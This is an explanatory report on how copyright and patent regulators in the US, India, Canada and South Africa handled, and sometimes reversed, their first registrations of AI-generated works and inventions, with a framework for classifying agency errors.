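# How regulators make and correct errors in their first AI cases

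## What counts as an error by a regulator

Patent offices, copyright offices, medical device regulators, financial supervisors and data protection authorities have had to decide cases about artificial intelligence (AI) under rules written with older technology in mind. Some of their first decisions did not last. On 15 September 2022 the US Copyright Office issued a registration certificate for *Zarya of the Dawn*, a graphic novel with images from an AI image generator. Five months later it cancelled the certificate and replaced it with a narrower registration, as the law firm Cooley reported in *US Copyright Office Grants Limited Registration for AI-Generated Graphic Novel* (2023).

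If the first certificate was a mistake, the examiner may have misread the law or applied it correctly to an incomplete application. Agencies also reverse decisions that were not mistakes, because new officials want different things from the same statute. An *agency error* is a decision that was wrong on the law, the facts or the procedure when the agency made it. A *policy change* is a reversal that follows from new aims or new leadership, whether or not the earlier decision was wrong. Telling the two apart takes some knowledge of what agencies do and who can correct them.

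### How agencies act

An agency has only the powers that a legislature gives it. American legal terms are convenient for describing those powers because one statute, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, sets default procedures for federal agencies in general. Regulators in other countries do much the same things under other names. The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) lists three main activities: making rules, deciding who receives a benefit or licence, and bringing enforcement actions. Issuing guidance is a fourth.

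Most of a regulator's work consists of deciding single cases, which lawyers call adjudication. The great majority of federal adjudications do not follow the formal courtroom model, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Informal Administrative Adjudication* (2021). Typically an examiner reads a file and grants or refuses the application. The Copyright Office receives roughly half a million applications a year and generally accepts the facts as the claimant gives them.

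A rule, by contrast, binds everyone it covers. The agency publishes a proposal, invites and considers comments, and then publishes the final text with a short statement of its basis and purpose. Agencies may generally also develop standards through individual orders, unless Congress has specified otherwise. The U.S. Supreme Court repeated this long-standing position in *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), a dispute about e-cigarettes. It matters a great deal with a new technology, because the first applicant's case can set the test for every later applicant.

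Guidance is an agency's published statement of how it will apply the law. Agencies can issue it quickly because the Administrative Procedure Act exempts interpretive statements from the comment procedure. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023), on works containing AI-generated material, took effect the day it was published, without a comment round. Staff follow guidance and applicants plan around it, but because it does not itself change the law, courts sometimes decline to review it.

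Enforcement covers investigations, bans, penalties and decisions not to act. American courts presume that they cannot review a decision not to enforce, because they consider the agency better placed to weigh the many factors involved.

### Routes of correction

The easiest correction is *reconsideration*, in which an agency reopens its own decision. For example, under the Copyright Office's regulation *Cancellation of completed registrations*, if the Office learns that a registered work is not copyrightable, it writes to the claimant with its reasons and allows 30 days for a reply. It then cancels the registration if it still finds that "the registration was made in error". The Office defended this power in the notice adopting the regulation, *Cancellation of Completed Registrations* (1985), arguing that courts presume a registered copyright is valid, so a registration the Office knew to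 be bad would unfairly burden the public and defendants in copyright suits.

An applicant who loses can often appeal within the agency. In 2018, one applicant asked the Copyright Office to register an image made by a computer. The Office refused, and after a series of internal appeals its Review Board upheld the refusal in February 2022.

An agency's final decision can be challenged in court. The challenger must show a concrete injury that the agency's action caused and that a ruling would probably remedy. The default time limit is six years. Since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, that period begins when the challenger suffers the injury, which may be long after the agency acted. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, because in 2024 the Supreme Court also ended the forty-year-old practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. They are much more restrained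 on matters of judgement, where they check whether the agency examined the relevant data and gave a reasoned explanation, and may not substitute their own preference for the agency's. If the explanation is inadequate, the court typically invalidates the decision or sends it back to the agency (*remittal*, or "remand" in American usage), according to the Congressional Research Service. The agency may then reach the same result with better reasons.

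Public comment comes earlier and applies mainly to rules. Anyone may point out a flaw in a proposal, and the agency must answer significant comments. In 2024 the Supreme Court suspended an air pollution rule during litigation because it found that the Environmental Protection Agency had probably failed to answer one comment adequately.

Finally, a legislature can rewrite the statute. In the United States, Congress can also overturn a particular rule under the Congressional Review Act by passing a joint resolution that the President signs. The Act covers only rules, as the Congressional Research Service explains, so Congress can't use it to overturn a mistaken decision in a single case.

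### Kinds of error

An agency that decides whether to allow something can make two kinds of error. A *wrongful grant* is an approval, registration or exemption that it should not have given. A *wrongful refusal* is a rejection, ban or penalty that it should not have issued.

A wrongful refusal is much more likely to be corrected than a wrongful grant. A refused applicant knows about the refusal, has a motive to contest it, and normally has the right to do so. The people harmed by a wrongful grant may never hear of it, and may lack the right to sue if they do. *Judicial Review of Agency Action*, a guide from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), gives the general principle that people can seek court review if they have suffered a legal wrong or the action has adversely affected them.

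Mistaken copyright registrations are especially hard for outsiders to get cancelled in the United States. The law professors Lauriat and Brauneis (2026) point out in *Cancelling Copyrights* that American courts can cancel invalid patents and trademark registrations but cannot cancel a copyright registration, and that the Copyright Office offers outsiders no procedure for challenging one. In its 1985 notice, the Office wrote that it would generally not respond favourably to requests from the public to cancel a registration.

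Errors also differ in what went wrong:

- An *error of law* is a misreading of the statute, or a claim to a power that the statute does not confer. The Supreme Court found one in the Department of Education's plan to cancel about $430 billion of student loans under a provision that allowed it to "waive or modify" certain requirements.
- An *error of fact* is reliance on something untrue.
- An *error of procedure* is the omission of a step that the law requires or that the agency had promised to take.

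A regulator can make a procedural error and still reach the right outcome. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had told makers of flavoured e-cigarettes that their marketing plans would be "critical" to their applications. In 2021 it refused the applications without evaluating the plans, "for the sake of efficiency". Before the Supreme Court, the agency did not contest the finding that this was an error. It argued that the error made no difference, because it had evaluated very similar plans from other companies and refused those too. The justices sent the question of whether the error made a difference back to the lower court.

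It is often hard to decide who is responsible for an error of fact. The 1985 copyright notice contains an example. A claimant submits a work that carries no copyright notice and gives a publication date in or after 1978. The Office registers it. The claimant then corrects the date to one before 1978, when publication without a notice forfeited protection, so the registration was invalid from the start. No examiner could have seen this in the file. The Office distinguished such cases from those in which the examiner should have noticed the defect, and it removed the phrase "an error of the Office" from its definition of cancellation because either side could be at fault.

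The same distinction is useful for regulators generally. A grant that rests on false information is wrongful no matter who supplied the information. It is an *agency* error if staff had enough information to see the problem, or could have obtained it by asking an ordinary question.

### Four grades of evidence

Outsiders seldom see an agency's reasoning in full, so the evidence that it erred varies in kind and in strength.

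An *admitted error* is one that the agency has acknowledged in an official document. An admission is usually the best evidence available, since officials have little to gain from admitting an error they didn't make. The content of the admission matters, because an agency may concede that it missed a step and still defend the result, as the FDA did.

An *overruled decision* is one that a court, tribunal or higher panel has set aside. How strongly this shows that the regulator erred depends on why the decision was set aside. A ruling that the agency lacked the power to act is strong evidence of an error of law, while a ruling that it explained itself badly does not settle whether the decision was right. Rulings can also be overturned. In 2022 a divided panel of a federal appeals court upheld the FDA's e-cigarette refusals. In 2024 the full court decided that the agency had changed its requirements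 without warning. In April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously vacated that judgment, finding no improper change on scientific evidence, comparisons between flavours or types of device. A report that listed the refusals as proven errors in 2024 would have had to withdraw most of that entry a year later.

A *contradicted decision* is or was legally in force, but later evidence has undermined its factual basis. For example, a regulator might approve a diagnostic program based on trial results that larger studies then fail to reproduce. No one has overruled the approval or apologised for it. The later evidence can show convincingly that the decision had a bad result, but whether the agency erred depends on what its staff could have known at the time.

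The weakest grade is the *disputed decision*, which informed critics call an error but the agency or other experts defend. An outsider can at most set out both arguments and judge which is stronger. A disputed decision may move to a stronger grade if a court rules or new data arrive.

### Error or change of policy

U.S. agencies may change a position without admitting that the old one was an error. Under what the U.S. Supreme Court calls the change-in-position doctrine, an agency must show that it knows it is changing its position, give good reasons, and consider people who relied on the old one. It need not show that the new reasons are better than the old. Repealing a rule can also end a lawsuit over it before a judge rules on the merits, because courts have dismissed such cases as moot, meaning that no live dispute remains.

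A reversal on its own is therefore poor evidence that the original decision was wrong. What officials write about it needs some care as well. Those who made the original decision will prefer to describe its end as a change of priorities. Successors who disliked it have every reason to call it unlawful. Three questions help to sort the cases:

1. Was the decision wrong on the law and the facts available at the time?
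2. Did the agency state, when it reversed the decision, that it had been wrong?
3. Would the reversal have come without a change of leadership?

A regulator's decision counts as an error if it was wrong given the facts available at the time. Where that is unclear, the agency's statement and the role of new leadership serve as evidence. Available facts include those in the agency's files and those a routine inquiry would have found, but not the results of studies that had not yet been done.

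In a clear hypothetical case, a lending regulator exempts a company's credit-scoring program from a reporting duty that applies above 10,000 customers, although the company's application gives the number as 40,000. Eight months later a clerk notices, and the agency revokes the exemption in a letter that acknowledges the misreading. The same officials are in charge throughout. This is a wrongful grant based on an error of fact, and the letter makes it an admitted error. The classification would be the same if a new head had arrived a week before the letter went out, because the agency had the correct figure on file when it granted the exemption.

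In a hard case, also invented, a rail safety regulator refuses to let a company inspect track with a program that reads camera images, because the statute requires inspection by "a competent person". The company sues. A year later, trials show that the program finds more cracks than human inspectors do, and the regulator's staff write a memo recommending approval. Then an election brings in a new director who favours automation. The director approves the program and announces that the agency had misread the statute, and the court dismisses the lawsuit as moot.

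The refusal was sound on the facts when the regulator made it, since the trials came afterwards. The law is less clear, because "a competent person" can be read either way and the one court that might have settled the meaning never did. The director's announcement fits the definition of an admitted error, but it is a weak admission because the director wanted the opposite outcome for other reasons. The memo suggests that the regulator would probably have granted approval even without the election, but it would have done so because of new evidence, which does not make the earlier refusal wrong. The refusal is best classed as a disputed decision unless a court in a later case settles what "a competent person" means.

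### Errors that nobody noticed

All of this applies only to errors that somebody has noticed and recorded, and many others probably go unnoticed. The US copyright register has gained more than 24 million records since 1978. Examiners check that a work shows a minimum of creativity and that the application is consistent with the submitted copy, but they do not investigate whether the claimant created the work. Lauriat and Brauneis found that invalid claims do reach the register and that few registrations are ever cancelled, so the number of cancellations is a poor guide to how many registrations should be cancelled.

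Errors in other kinds of decision can also go unnoticed. A small company whose product is wrongly refused may drop it rather than pay for an appeal. When a regulator fails to enforce a rule, there is no order to challenge. A decision that later evidence would contradict comes to light only if someone funds the study. Known errors are therefore more likely to involve decisions that hurt a party with lawyers or drew attention from researchers or the press. The first AI cases drew much more of that attention than routine ones, so they will tend to look worse than an agency's ordinary work even if they were not.

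## Works and inventions registered without checking who made them

Every office that keeps a register has to decide how much of each application to check. Under *substantive examination*, staff check whether the application meets the legal conditions. Under *formal examination*, they check only whether the applicant filled in the boxes, attached the right documents and paid the fee. Under *automatic registration*, a computer accepts the form and issues a certificate without anyone reading it.

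All of these offices have difficulty establishing who made a work or an invention, because they usually have only the applicant's word. This caused limited trouble when the author was always human, since a false name on a form tended to wrong a particular person who could complain. Now an applicant can claim authorship of a picture made by an image generator, and there is no cheated author to object. If the applicant instead names the program as the author, anyone who reads the form can see the legal problem.

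### Zarya of the Dawn

Kris Kashtanova, an artist and AI consultant, wrote the text of *Zarya of the Dawn*, the 18-page graphic novel whose first copyright certificate lasted only five months. The pictures came from Midjourney, which generates images from written prompts. In the copyright application, Kashtanova claimed authorship of a "comic book". The application did not mention AI or exclude any part of the work, according to Mondaq's *US Copyright Office Partially Allows Registration of Work Having AI Generated Images*. The certificate of 15 September 2022 therefore covered the whole work, including the pictures.

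Kashtanova then publicised the registration. Posts on social media described how Midjourney had made the images, and news outlets presented the certificate as the first known registration of an AI-generated work. After Copyright Office staff saw these accounts, the Office wrote to Kashtanova on 28 October 2022 that it intended to cancel the registration unless it received evidence of "substantial human involvement" in making the book. Kashtanova's lawyer, Van Lindberg, replied that Midjourney was merely a tool that had helped an artist create pictures. He argued that even if the Office disagreed, the book still qualified as a compilation because Kashtanova had selected and arranged the text and images. Manatt's *A New Dawn for Copyright?* sets out both arguments.

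While the Office was considering the reply, a new database it was testing, the Copyright Public Records System, wrongly showed the registration as cancelled. A friend of Kashtanova's found the entry on 23 January 2023, and Kashtanova, who had heard nothing from the Office, took it as the final answer. The trade press did too. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Pilot Public Records System Mistakenly Reflects Cancellation of Registration* (2023) first appeared as a report of an apparently final cancellation, with comments on what it might mean for Adobe and for a lawsuit over digital collectibles. The next day the Office announced that it had not made a decision. Its older catalogue, which was still the official one, showed the correct status, and the Office blamed an "interoperability problem" in the pilot system. The Office acknowledged this small error within about a day because the person it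 affected had a lawyer and a following.

The actual decision came on 21 February 2023. The replacement certificate covered Kashtanova's text and the selection, coordination and arrangement of the text and pictures, but not the individual pictures. The Office reasoned that someone who types prompts into Midjourney influences the result but cannot predict or control it closely enough to count as its author. The arrangement was protected because a person had chosen which pictures to use and in what order. On the same principle, an editor can hold copyright in an anthology without having written any of the poems.

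The new certificate kept the original effective date, and the Office said it would add a note to the public record linking the two registrations, according to The Fashion Law's (2023) report on the letter. The date matters because some remedies for infringement in the United States are available only if the owner registered before the infringement began.

Responsibility for the first certificate depends partly on whether the book's cover disclosed how the pictures were made. The cover carries Kashtanova's name and the word "Midjourney", which Kashtanova cited as proof of openness about the tool. The Office answered that the word on the cover did not notify it that a program had made some or all of the pictures. It judged the application incorrect or, at the least, substantively incomplete.

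The Office's answer is reasonable for September 2022. Midjourney had opened to the general public only that July, and an examiner could easily have taken the word for a pen name or a publisher. Still, the cover carried a second name that was not on the form, which was a good reason to email the applicant. The staff were partly at fault, but the form was the larger problem. It had places for the author's name and for excluded material, but nothing that would have prompted an honest applicant to mention software. The Office addressed this in March 2023, when it issued guidance requiring applicants to disclose AI-generated content.

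The registration was a wrongful grant, since the Office itself concluded that the certificate covered too much. It was not an admitted agency error, because the Office attributed the mistake to the application. The mistake was discovered only because the applicant had announced using the software. Someone who made a similar book that autumn and kept quiet about the software would probably still hold a full registration.

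### Suryast in India

*Suryast*, Hindi for "sunset", began as a photograph taken by Ankit Sahni, an intellectual property lawyer in New Delhi. Sahni gave the photograph to the RAGHAV Artificial Intelligence Painting App, which the engineer Raghav Gupta had developed for him in 2019. He also gave it a copy of Vincent van Gogh's *The Starry Night* and a number that set how strongly to apply the painting's style. The app produced the new picture by neural style transfer, in which an *artificial neural network*, a program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights adjusted during training, redraws one image with the colours and brushwork of another.

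Sahni applied to the Indian Copyright Office to register two AI-generated pictures, claiming to own both. One application named RAGHAV as the only author, and the Office rejected it. The other, for *Suryast*, named Sahni and RAGHAV as co-authors, and the Office registered it in November 2020. Managing IP's *India recognises AI as co-author of copyrighted artwork* made the story public in August 2021.

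The rejection suggests that somebody had looked at the author box and seen a difficulty. If a program cannot be an author, it cannot be a co-author either. The staff may have registered the work because Sahni was a human who could own the rights, without asking about the other name. If so, they made an error of law with all the relevant facts in front of them, which is a different failure from the one in *Zarya*.

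Outsiders had little chance to notice the registration for about nine months. Sahni had mentioned it in confidential submissions to a parliamentary committee and spoke about it only after the committee published its report in July 2021. He told Managing IP that he expected someone to challenge the registration in court.

Instead, the Copyright Office itself sent Sahni a withdrawal notice on 25 November 2021, Managing IP reported in *Indian Copyright Office issues withdrawal notice to AI co-author*. The Office asked about RAGHAV's legal status and pointed him to the Copyright Act, which defines the author of an artistic work as the artist and the author of a computer-generated work as "the person who causes the work ...". The Office should have raised these questions the year before, when it registered the work.

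Sahni replied on 8 December that the Registrar of Copyrights had no power to withdraw a registration. He argued that India's trade mark and patent statutes expressly allow officials to review their own decisions but the Copyright Act does not, so the Registrar, like any other party, could only petition a high court to rectify the register. He also argued that the Copyright Act did not define "person", and that India's general law on interpreting statutes defines the word to include artificial persons.

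Nobody seems to have settled whether the Indian office had the power to cancel a registration itself. If Sahni was right that it did not, the office would need a judge to undo a grant it recognised as wrongful. The US Copyright Office can cancel a registration under a regulation it adopted for the purpose.

It is unclear whether the registration was ever cancelled. CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic, told a court in its *Notice of Application* (2024) that *Suryast* still appeared in the Indian register despite the earlier notice, and repeated this a year later. Yet Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes the recognition of RAGHAV as "subsequently withdrawn". The guide may have treated the notice as a cancellation, although it only asked for an explanation. CIPPIC's account is the more specific of the two.

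On 31 August 2026 the same office worked through the legal question in a different case. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, had applied in May 2022 to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture the US Copyright Office had refused a few months earlier. He named DABUS, an AI system he had built, as the author and himself as the owner. Sahni was his lead lawyer in India. The application was still undecided in April 2026, when the Delhi High Court gave the office eight weeks to decide, according to ThePrint's *If AI creates, who is the author?* (2026).

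The proceedings show what checking the authorship of a work involves. The Registrar appointed a senior advocate as an independent adviser and held three hearings. Thaler had to say whether DABUS had written its own source code, chosen its own training method and trained itself on artwork without human help. He maintained that DABUS had produced the final picture without a prompt or any human intervention at that stage, but he had built and configured the system, taken the photographs it learned from and written short descriptions to go with them.

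The examination also led the Registrar to drop an objection about originality. In May the office had objected that the picture was the output of a "non-conscious, statistical pattern completion process" and might not be original. In the Indian Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Order* (2026), the Registrar accepted that the picture met the modest Indian standard of originality, but refused the application because it named DABUS as the author. DABUS was neither a human being nor an entity, such as a company, that the law treats as a person, so it could not be an author, own rights or sign them over to Thaler. The Registrar added that, on Thaler's own account of the facts, Thaler was the person who had caused the work to be created. Before refusing the application, the office had offered him the chance to name himself as the author, but he declined.

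The Registrar also wrote that the lack of a rival claimant does not authorise entering inconsistent particulars. The Registrar explained that someone who wants a licence has to be able to find out from the register who can grant one, and cannot tell if the entry names an author and an owner who have no legal connection.

The order covers only Thaler's application, but its reasoning also applies to RAGHAV, which, like DABUS, has no legal personality. On that reasoning, Sahni would probably qualify as the author of *Suryast* in India, because he took the photograph, chose the painting and the number, and started the program. The Registrar would then need only to remove RAGHAV's name from the registration. That conclusion is debatable. Nanda and Subramanian (2026), in *Originality Without Authorship*, criticise the Registrar for switching standards. They argue that the foreign cases cited in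 the order treat the author as the person with creative control over the expression, while the Registrar credited Thaler largely for starting the process.

The registration form is part of the difficulty. As a fallback, Thaler had offered to be registered as the author if the register also recorded that DABUS had generated the picture. The Indian register has a column for remarks, but the Registrar refused to make an entry on Thaler's conditions and left open whether a neutral note about the technology would be acceptable. According to the order, the wider question might need a uniform policy or new forms. Nanda and Subramanian favour recording the use of AI, because the public relies on the register and a factual note need not make anyone an author. If such a note had been available in 2020, Sahni could have named RAGHAV there instead of in the author box.

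### Suryast in Canada

On 1 December 2021, six days after the Indian office sent its notice, Sahni completed an online form at the Canadian Intellectual Property Office (CIPO) and received registration number 1188619. The entry lists him and RAGHAV as authors, at the same address in India.

No Canadian official had considered whether a program could be an author, because no official reviews copyright applications submitted online. The Canadian Intellectual Property Office (CIPO) does not accept copies of works, before or after registration. It told the Samuelson-Glushko Canadian Internet Policy and Public Interest Clinic (CIPPIC), part of the University of Ottawa's law faculty, that its system generates online certificates "instantaneously", that it does not verify ownership "or any other particulars" on the form, and that applicants are responsible for complying with the law. CIPPIC's *Memorandum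 of Fact and Law of the Applicant* reproduces these replies.

The certificate costs about $63 and is issued without any check. In *Fair Dealing Week 2026*, a post on his blog, the Canadian copyright lawyer Howard Knopf (HPK, 2026) more or less treats it as too trivial to worry about. He points out that he could register a roll of toilet paper decorated with an AI-made picture, and the computer would accept his payment without checking anything. In his opinion, the *Suryast* entry set no precedent because CIPO decided nothing.

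CIPPIC argues that the entry still has effects. Under the Canadian Copyright Act, a court presumes that copyright exists in a registered work and that the registered owner owns it, so anyone who disagrees has to prove otherwise. Several law firms also told their clients that Canada was among the first countries to register a copyright with an AI co-author. Knopf replies that the presumption is weak, citing a 2021 Federal Court ruling that courts decide how much weight to give a certificate as evidence. He is probably right that Sahni would gain little from the certificate in an infringement suit. The misunderstanding abroad is better documented. Foreign readers assumed that registration meant somebody had checked who made the work.

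CIPPIC asked CIPO to correct the entry. CIPO refused and advised the clinic to seek legal advice and go to court. The Registrar of Copyrights could have gone to court instead, since the Act allows the Registrar, as well as "any interested person", to ask the Federal Court to rectify the register. The clinic also wrote to Sahni, got no answer, and applied to the court on 8 July 2024. It seeks a declaration that no copyright exists in *Suryast* and an order removing the entry. Failing that, it wants the court to declare Sahni the sole author and strike out RAGHAV's name.

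Much of CIPPIC's evidence comes from the other side's affidavits of May 2025, in which Sahni and Gupta stated that RAGHAV had interpreted the inputs and that a user might be unable to control the result. CIPPIC argues from these statements that Sahni contributed only ideas, which copyright does not protect. It also argues that Canadian law requires an author's "skill and judgment". Sahni says that he and RAGHAV each made an essential contribution, that the Act already accepts non-human "makers" of films, and that the registration honestly records how the picture was made. His lawyers add that the court owes the Registrar some deference, because the Registrar has determined that rigorous examination is unnecessary.

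The argument for deference is weak. Courts defer to officials who have weighed evidence or applied expertise, but a computer registered this picture after taking a payment. Running the register without examination was a real decision, but it was about the whole system and involved no judgement of this picture.

The court may first have to decide whether CIPPIC has the right to bring the case. Knopf argues that an "interested person" must be an author, an owner, a party to a dispute over the work or someone in a similar position, and that being interested in the subject isn't enough. He also cites a 2021 judgment in which the Supreme Court of Canada declined to rule without a live dispute between the parties. CIPPIC answers that a public interest group should be able to challenge the entry because no private party has any reason to, since *Suryast* infringes nobody's rights. Sahni, according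 to CIPPIC, takes no position on CIPPIC's right to bring the case. Knopf finds the arrangement suspiciously friendly, because Sahni has called his registrations "legal test cases" and has accepted CIPPIC's account of the background.

The clinic's argument is stronger on practical grounds. If only rivals can apply, a false entry that harms no rival stays on the register permanently unless the Registrar acts, and CIPO has said that is not its job. Parliament could have intended that result, but it is hard to see why.

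In June 2026 the Federal Court allowed Music Publishers Canada, an industry group, to take part in the case, and the group filed its submissions on 15 July (Music Publishers Canada, 2026). It argues that only a human being can be an author, and that courts should decide case by case whether a person using AI tools contributed enough skill and judgement. That filing is the latest step on record, and no judgment had come to light by early December 2026, five years after the computer issued the certificate.

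Canada's error came from the design of its registration system rather than from any one official. The form let an applicant enter a program's name as the author, and staff never saw the entry. The system leaves all checking to a later lawsuit, which in most cases nobody will bring.

### Suryast in the United States

Ballard Spahr (2023) noted that Sahni applied to the US Copyright Office the day he obtained the Canadian certificate, again naming himself and RAGHAV as authors. The US Office required him to submit a copy of the picture and explain how he had made it. It refused registration in June 2022, saying it could not separate his contribution from the finished image RAGHAV had generated. Skadden's *Copyright Office Rejects Application for AI-Generated Work Based on a Photograph* (2023) describes the stages that followed.

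Sahni asked for reconsideration in September 2022, arguing that a work does not have to be entirely human-made to qualify. The Office accepted that he might have rights in his original photograph, but the application was for the altered picture. It therefore treated *Suryast* as a derivative work, a new work based on an existing one, and concluded that no human had made the alterations. In July 2023 Sahni appealed to the Office's Review Board, arguing among other things that RAGHAV was only an assistive tool. The Board upheld the refusal on 11 December 2023 in the US Copyright Office's *Second Request for Reconsideration for Refusal to Register SURYAST* (2023). National Law Review's *Artificial Inspiration?* (2023) quotes its finding that Sahni had "exerted insufficient creative control" over the picture.

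The facts were the same as in India and Canada, but the US staff obtained them before deciding and gave reasons that Sahni could dispute point by point. Those reasons may still be wrong. Under the approach of the 2026 Indian order, choosing the inputs and starting the process might have been enough to make him the author. Even when an examination reaches the wrong answer, it leaves a record that makes the error easier to contest.

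The order of the American cases helps to show that the *Zarya* error came from a missing fact. The Office had already refused Thaler's picture in February 2022 and *Suryast* in June, so it had a settled view of the law when it issued the *Zarya* certificate that September. It did not know that a program had made the pictures, because Kashtanova's form left the tool out. Thaler and Sahni had disclosed the use of a program in the author box, and the Office refused both applications. An office that relies on what applicants write will tend to catch people running test cases and miss those who, innocently or otherwise, leave out the program's role.

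### A South African patent with a machine as inventor

Thaler's campaign for DABUS has covered inventions as well as pictures. He filed patent applications in 18 jurisdictions, naming DABUS as the inventor. One was for a food container, and the South African patent office granted it in July 2021 with Thaler as owner and DABUS as sole inventor.

A patent office that carries out substantive examination searches earlier publications to judge whether an invention is new and whether it would have been obvious to a skilled person. The South African office checks only that applications meet formal requirements, and the courts consider the other questions if someone sues. Some commentators concluded at the time that the grant was an oversight, to be expected when nobody examines the invention itself.

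If the South African grant was a mistake, the lack of substantive examination arguably does not fully excuse it, because naming the inventor is itself a formality. A clerk who never looks at the container still has to check that the form names an inventor. South Africa's Patents Act refers to the inventor as "him" and requires the applicant to provide proof of title or authority. Thaler did not claim to be the inventor, so he needed to get the right to the invention from some other source, but the only inventor on the form was a machine that could not own anything or sign a transfer. A formal examination was enough to catch the problem at the European Patent Office, which had refused the same application in January 2020 because of the inventor designation, before anyone had assessed the container.

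Thaldar and Naidoo (2021), two law scholars at the University of KwaZulu-Natal, argue in *AI inventorship* that the grant was the right decision under South African law, "whether intentional or not". They point out that South African courts interpret statutes according to their purpose, and that the government's intellectual property policy describes patents as a means of promoting innovation and economic growth. If AI systems can invent, a rule that only humans count as inventors would leave useful inventions without protection, so in their view "inventor" should include an AI system despite the pronoun.

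Thaldar and Naidoo also argue that Thaler had title to the invention. The Act requires proof of title but does not limit it to a transfer from the inventor. Under an established rule of property law, the owner of a thing also owns its fruits, as a farmer owns the apples from his trees, so Thaler owned what DABUS invented because he owned DABUS. The European office had objected that an inventor must be capable of holding rights, which an AI system is not. Thaldar and Naidoo reply that when an inventor dies before the application is filed, the form must still name the dead inventor, who can hold no rights, and the patent goes to the estate.

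The example is clever but doesn't fully support their argument. A dead inventor was once a person who held rights, which the estate takes over by succession, but DABUS never had any to pass on. The rule about fruits is a better reply because it doesn't depend on a transfer, but its application to ideas is contestable. In the Indian copyright case, the Registrar rejected a similar claim in 2026, holding that owning a computer does not by itself give the owner copyright in everything it produces. That decision applied a different statute in another country, and no South African court has ruled on the point.

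Thaldar and Naidoo also drew support from Australia. The patent office there had rejected Thaler's application, but days after news of the South African grant, a Federal Court judge, Jonathan Beach, set the rejection aside. He held that an inventor need not be a person and that the office had confused inventing with owning. Thaldar and Naidoo described the South African decision as vindicated. An appeal court later overturned Beach's judgment, so it no longer supports their view, and much of the reasoning they borrowed from it has lost its authority.

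The United States Patent and Trademark Office had refused the application in April 2020. It relied partly on words such as "himself" and "herself" in the statute, and partly on the principle that inventing requires a mental act of conception, which it thought an AI system could not perform. Beach had criticised that kind of argument as circular, because the conclusion that machines don't think follows from defining thought as something that happens in a human brain. Thaldar and Naidoo quote the passage with approval, and the criticism has some force whatever became of the judgment. But it does not solve the ownership problem, which was the main obstacle in Europe.

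The grant is best classed as a disputed decision, though the case against it is stronger, because the formal requirements raised a question that the office gives no sign of having asked. With the phrase "whether intentional or not", the grant's defenders concede that nobody outside the office knows whether an official considered DABUS's status. Either an official did, and the office took an unusual legal position without explaining it, or staff missed a machine's name in a box they were there to check. In both cases, the design of the South African register made an unexplained grant more likely, because an office that leaves validity to the courts has little reason to write down its reasoning.

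Anyone may apply to have a South African patent revoked, so an outsider would not face the dispute over standing in CIPPIC's Canadian case. A competitor who wanted to sell the container would have the best reason to apply. Nobody appears to have done so, and in April 2026 ThePrint still counted South Africa as the only clear grant among Thaler's 18 attempts.

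## General rules written from the first few cases

After an awkward first case, an agency usually writes down how its staff should handle the next one. The risk is *overgeneralisation*, turning the facts of one early case into a rule for a technology that is still changing. Such a rule tends to combine a reading of the law, which may stay valid for decades, with a belief about what the technology can do, which may be out of date within a year. The rule was not an error if that belief was true when the agency wrote it, but every later decision that applies the rule to a newer tool depends on the belief still being true.

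### The copyright guidance of March 2023

The US Copyright Office published its registration guidance on 16 March 2023, a little over three weeks after it had cut back the registration of *Zarya of the Dawn*. By then other applicants had named AI programs as authors or co-authors, and some had mentioned a program only in a work's title or acknowledgements. The Office told applicants that they had a duty to disclose AI-generated content and to explain briefly what a human had contributed. They had to claim only the human part and exclude any AI-generated material that was more than trivial. Applicants who were unsure could state that the work contained such material and wait for the Office to contact them.

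The duty also applied to existing registrations, so anyone whose registration did not disclose AI-generated material had to correct it. Otherwise the Office might cancel the registration, or a court might disregard it in an infringement suit if the owner had knowingly given false information.

The duty to disclose generalised well from *Zarya*, where the Office had lacked a fact it needed, because such a duty works the same way whatever the software can do. The Office also had to decide what would count as a human contribution, and it relied on a view of the technology to do so. It wrote that when a system receives only a prompt and produces a complex work in response, the technology determines the expression. It compared the prompt to the instructions a client gives a commissioned artist.

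In August 2023 the U.S. Copyright Office opened a public inquiry, which received more than 10,000 comments. The Office published its conclusions on 29 January 2025 in the second part of *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*. It found no need for new legislation and confirmed that an author does not lose copyright protection by using AI as an assisting tool. It also kept its position that, with current, generally available technology, prompts alone do not give a user enough control over the output to count as its author.

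### Why prompts give too little control

The Office has set out its reasoning in several documents, most fully in a court brief of January 2026, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). It comes down to five premises:

1. Only a human being can be an author.
2. Copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea and leaves the idea itself free for anyone to use.
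3. A person who supplies an idea and approves the result is not the author of the result. An American appeals court held that a home builder who gave a contractor a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan, and later approved the drawings, had not become their author. The position changes if the helper merely transcribes. Another court accepted that a man could be the author of a composite map because he had directed the printer in specific detail.
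4. A prompt works like the builder's sketch. The user says what the picture should show, and the program decides how it will look.
5. Rewriting the prompt many times does not change this, because each attempt produces a fresh result that the user can only take or leave.

Someone who only writes prompts is therefore not the author of the picture. The premises about authors, ideas and helpers are legal, so new software cannot make them false. But whether the program decides how the picture will look, and whether each attempt starts afresh, are factual questions about particular machines.

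The Office's evidence on those questions came largely from one product, Midjourney, as it worked in 2022 and 2023. Its guidance cited Midjourney's help pages, where the company described prompts as influencing the output. The brief has more examples. Midjourney warned users that asking for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake, and that anything they left out would be "randomized". The prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve pitchers that differed in shape, shade and the colour of the owl's eyes. A request for a happy white bunny with low ears produced four pictures, several with the ears up.

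This is good evidence for Midjourney at that time, but how far the conclusion extends to other systems is less clear. Managing IP's *Weekly take* quickly suggested that the *Zarya* decision might have limited application because it depended on how Midjourney operates. The Office also restricted its claim in the guidance to technologies "currently available" and added that the analysis would depend on the facts of each case. The 2025 report qualifies its position in the same way, and Skadden's *Copyright Office Publishes Report on Copyrightability of AI-Generated Materials* (2025) told clients that the conclusion on prompts could change as the technology evolved.

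Part of it changed almost immediately. In its brief the Office acknowledged that models released in early 2025 give users some ability to edit an image step by step in plain English. A user can ask for a green dress instead of a red one and keep most of the picture, so each new attempt no longer has to start afresh.

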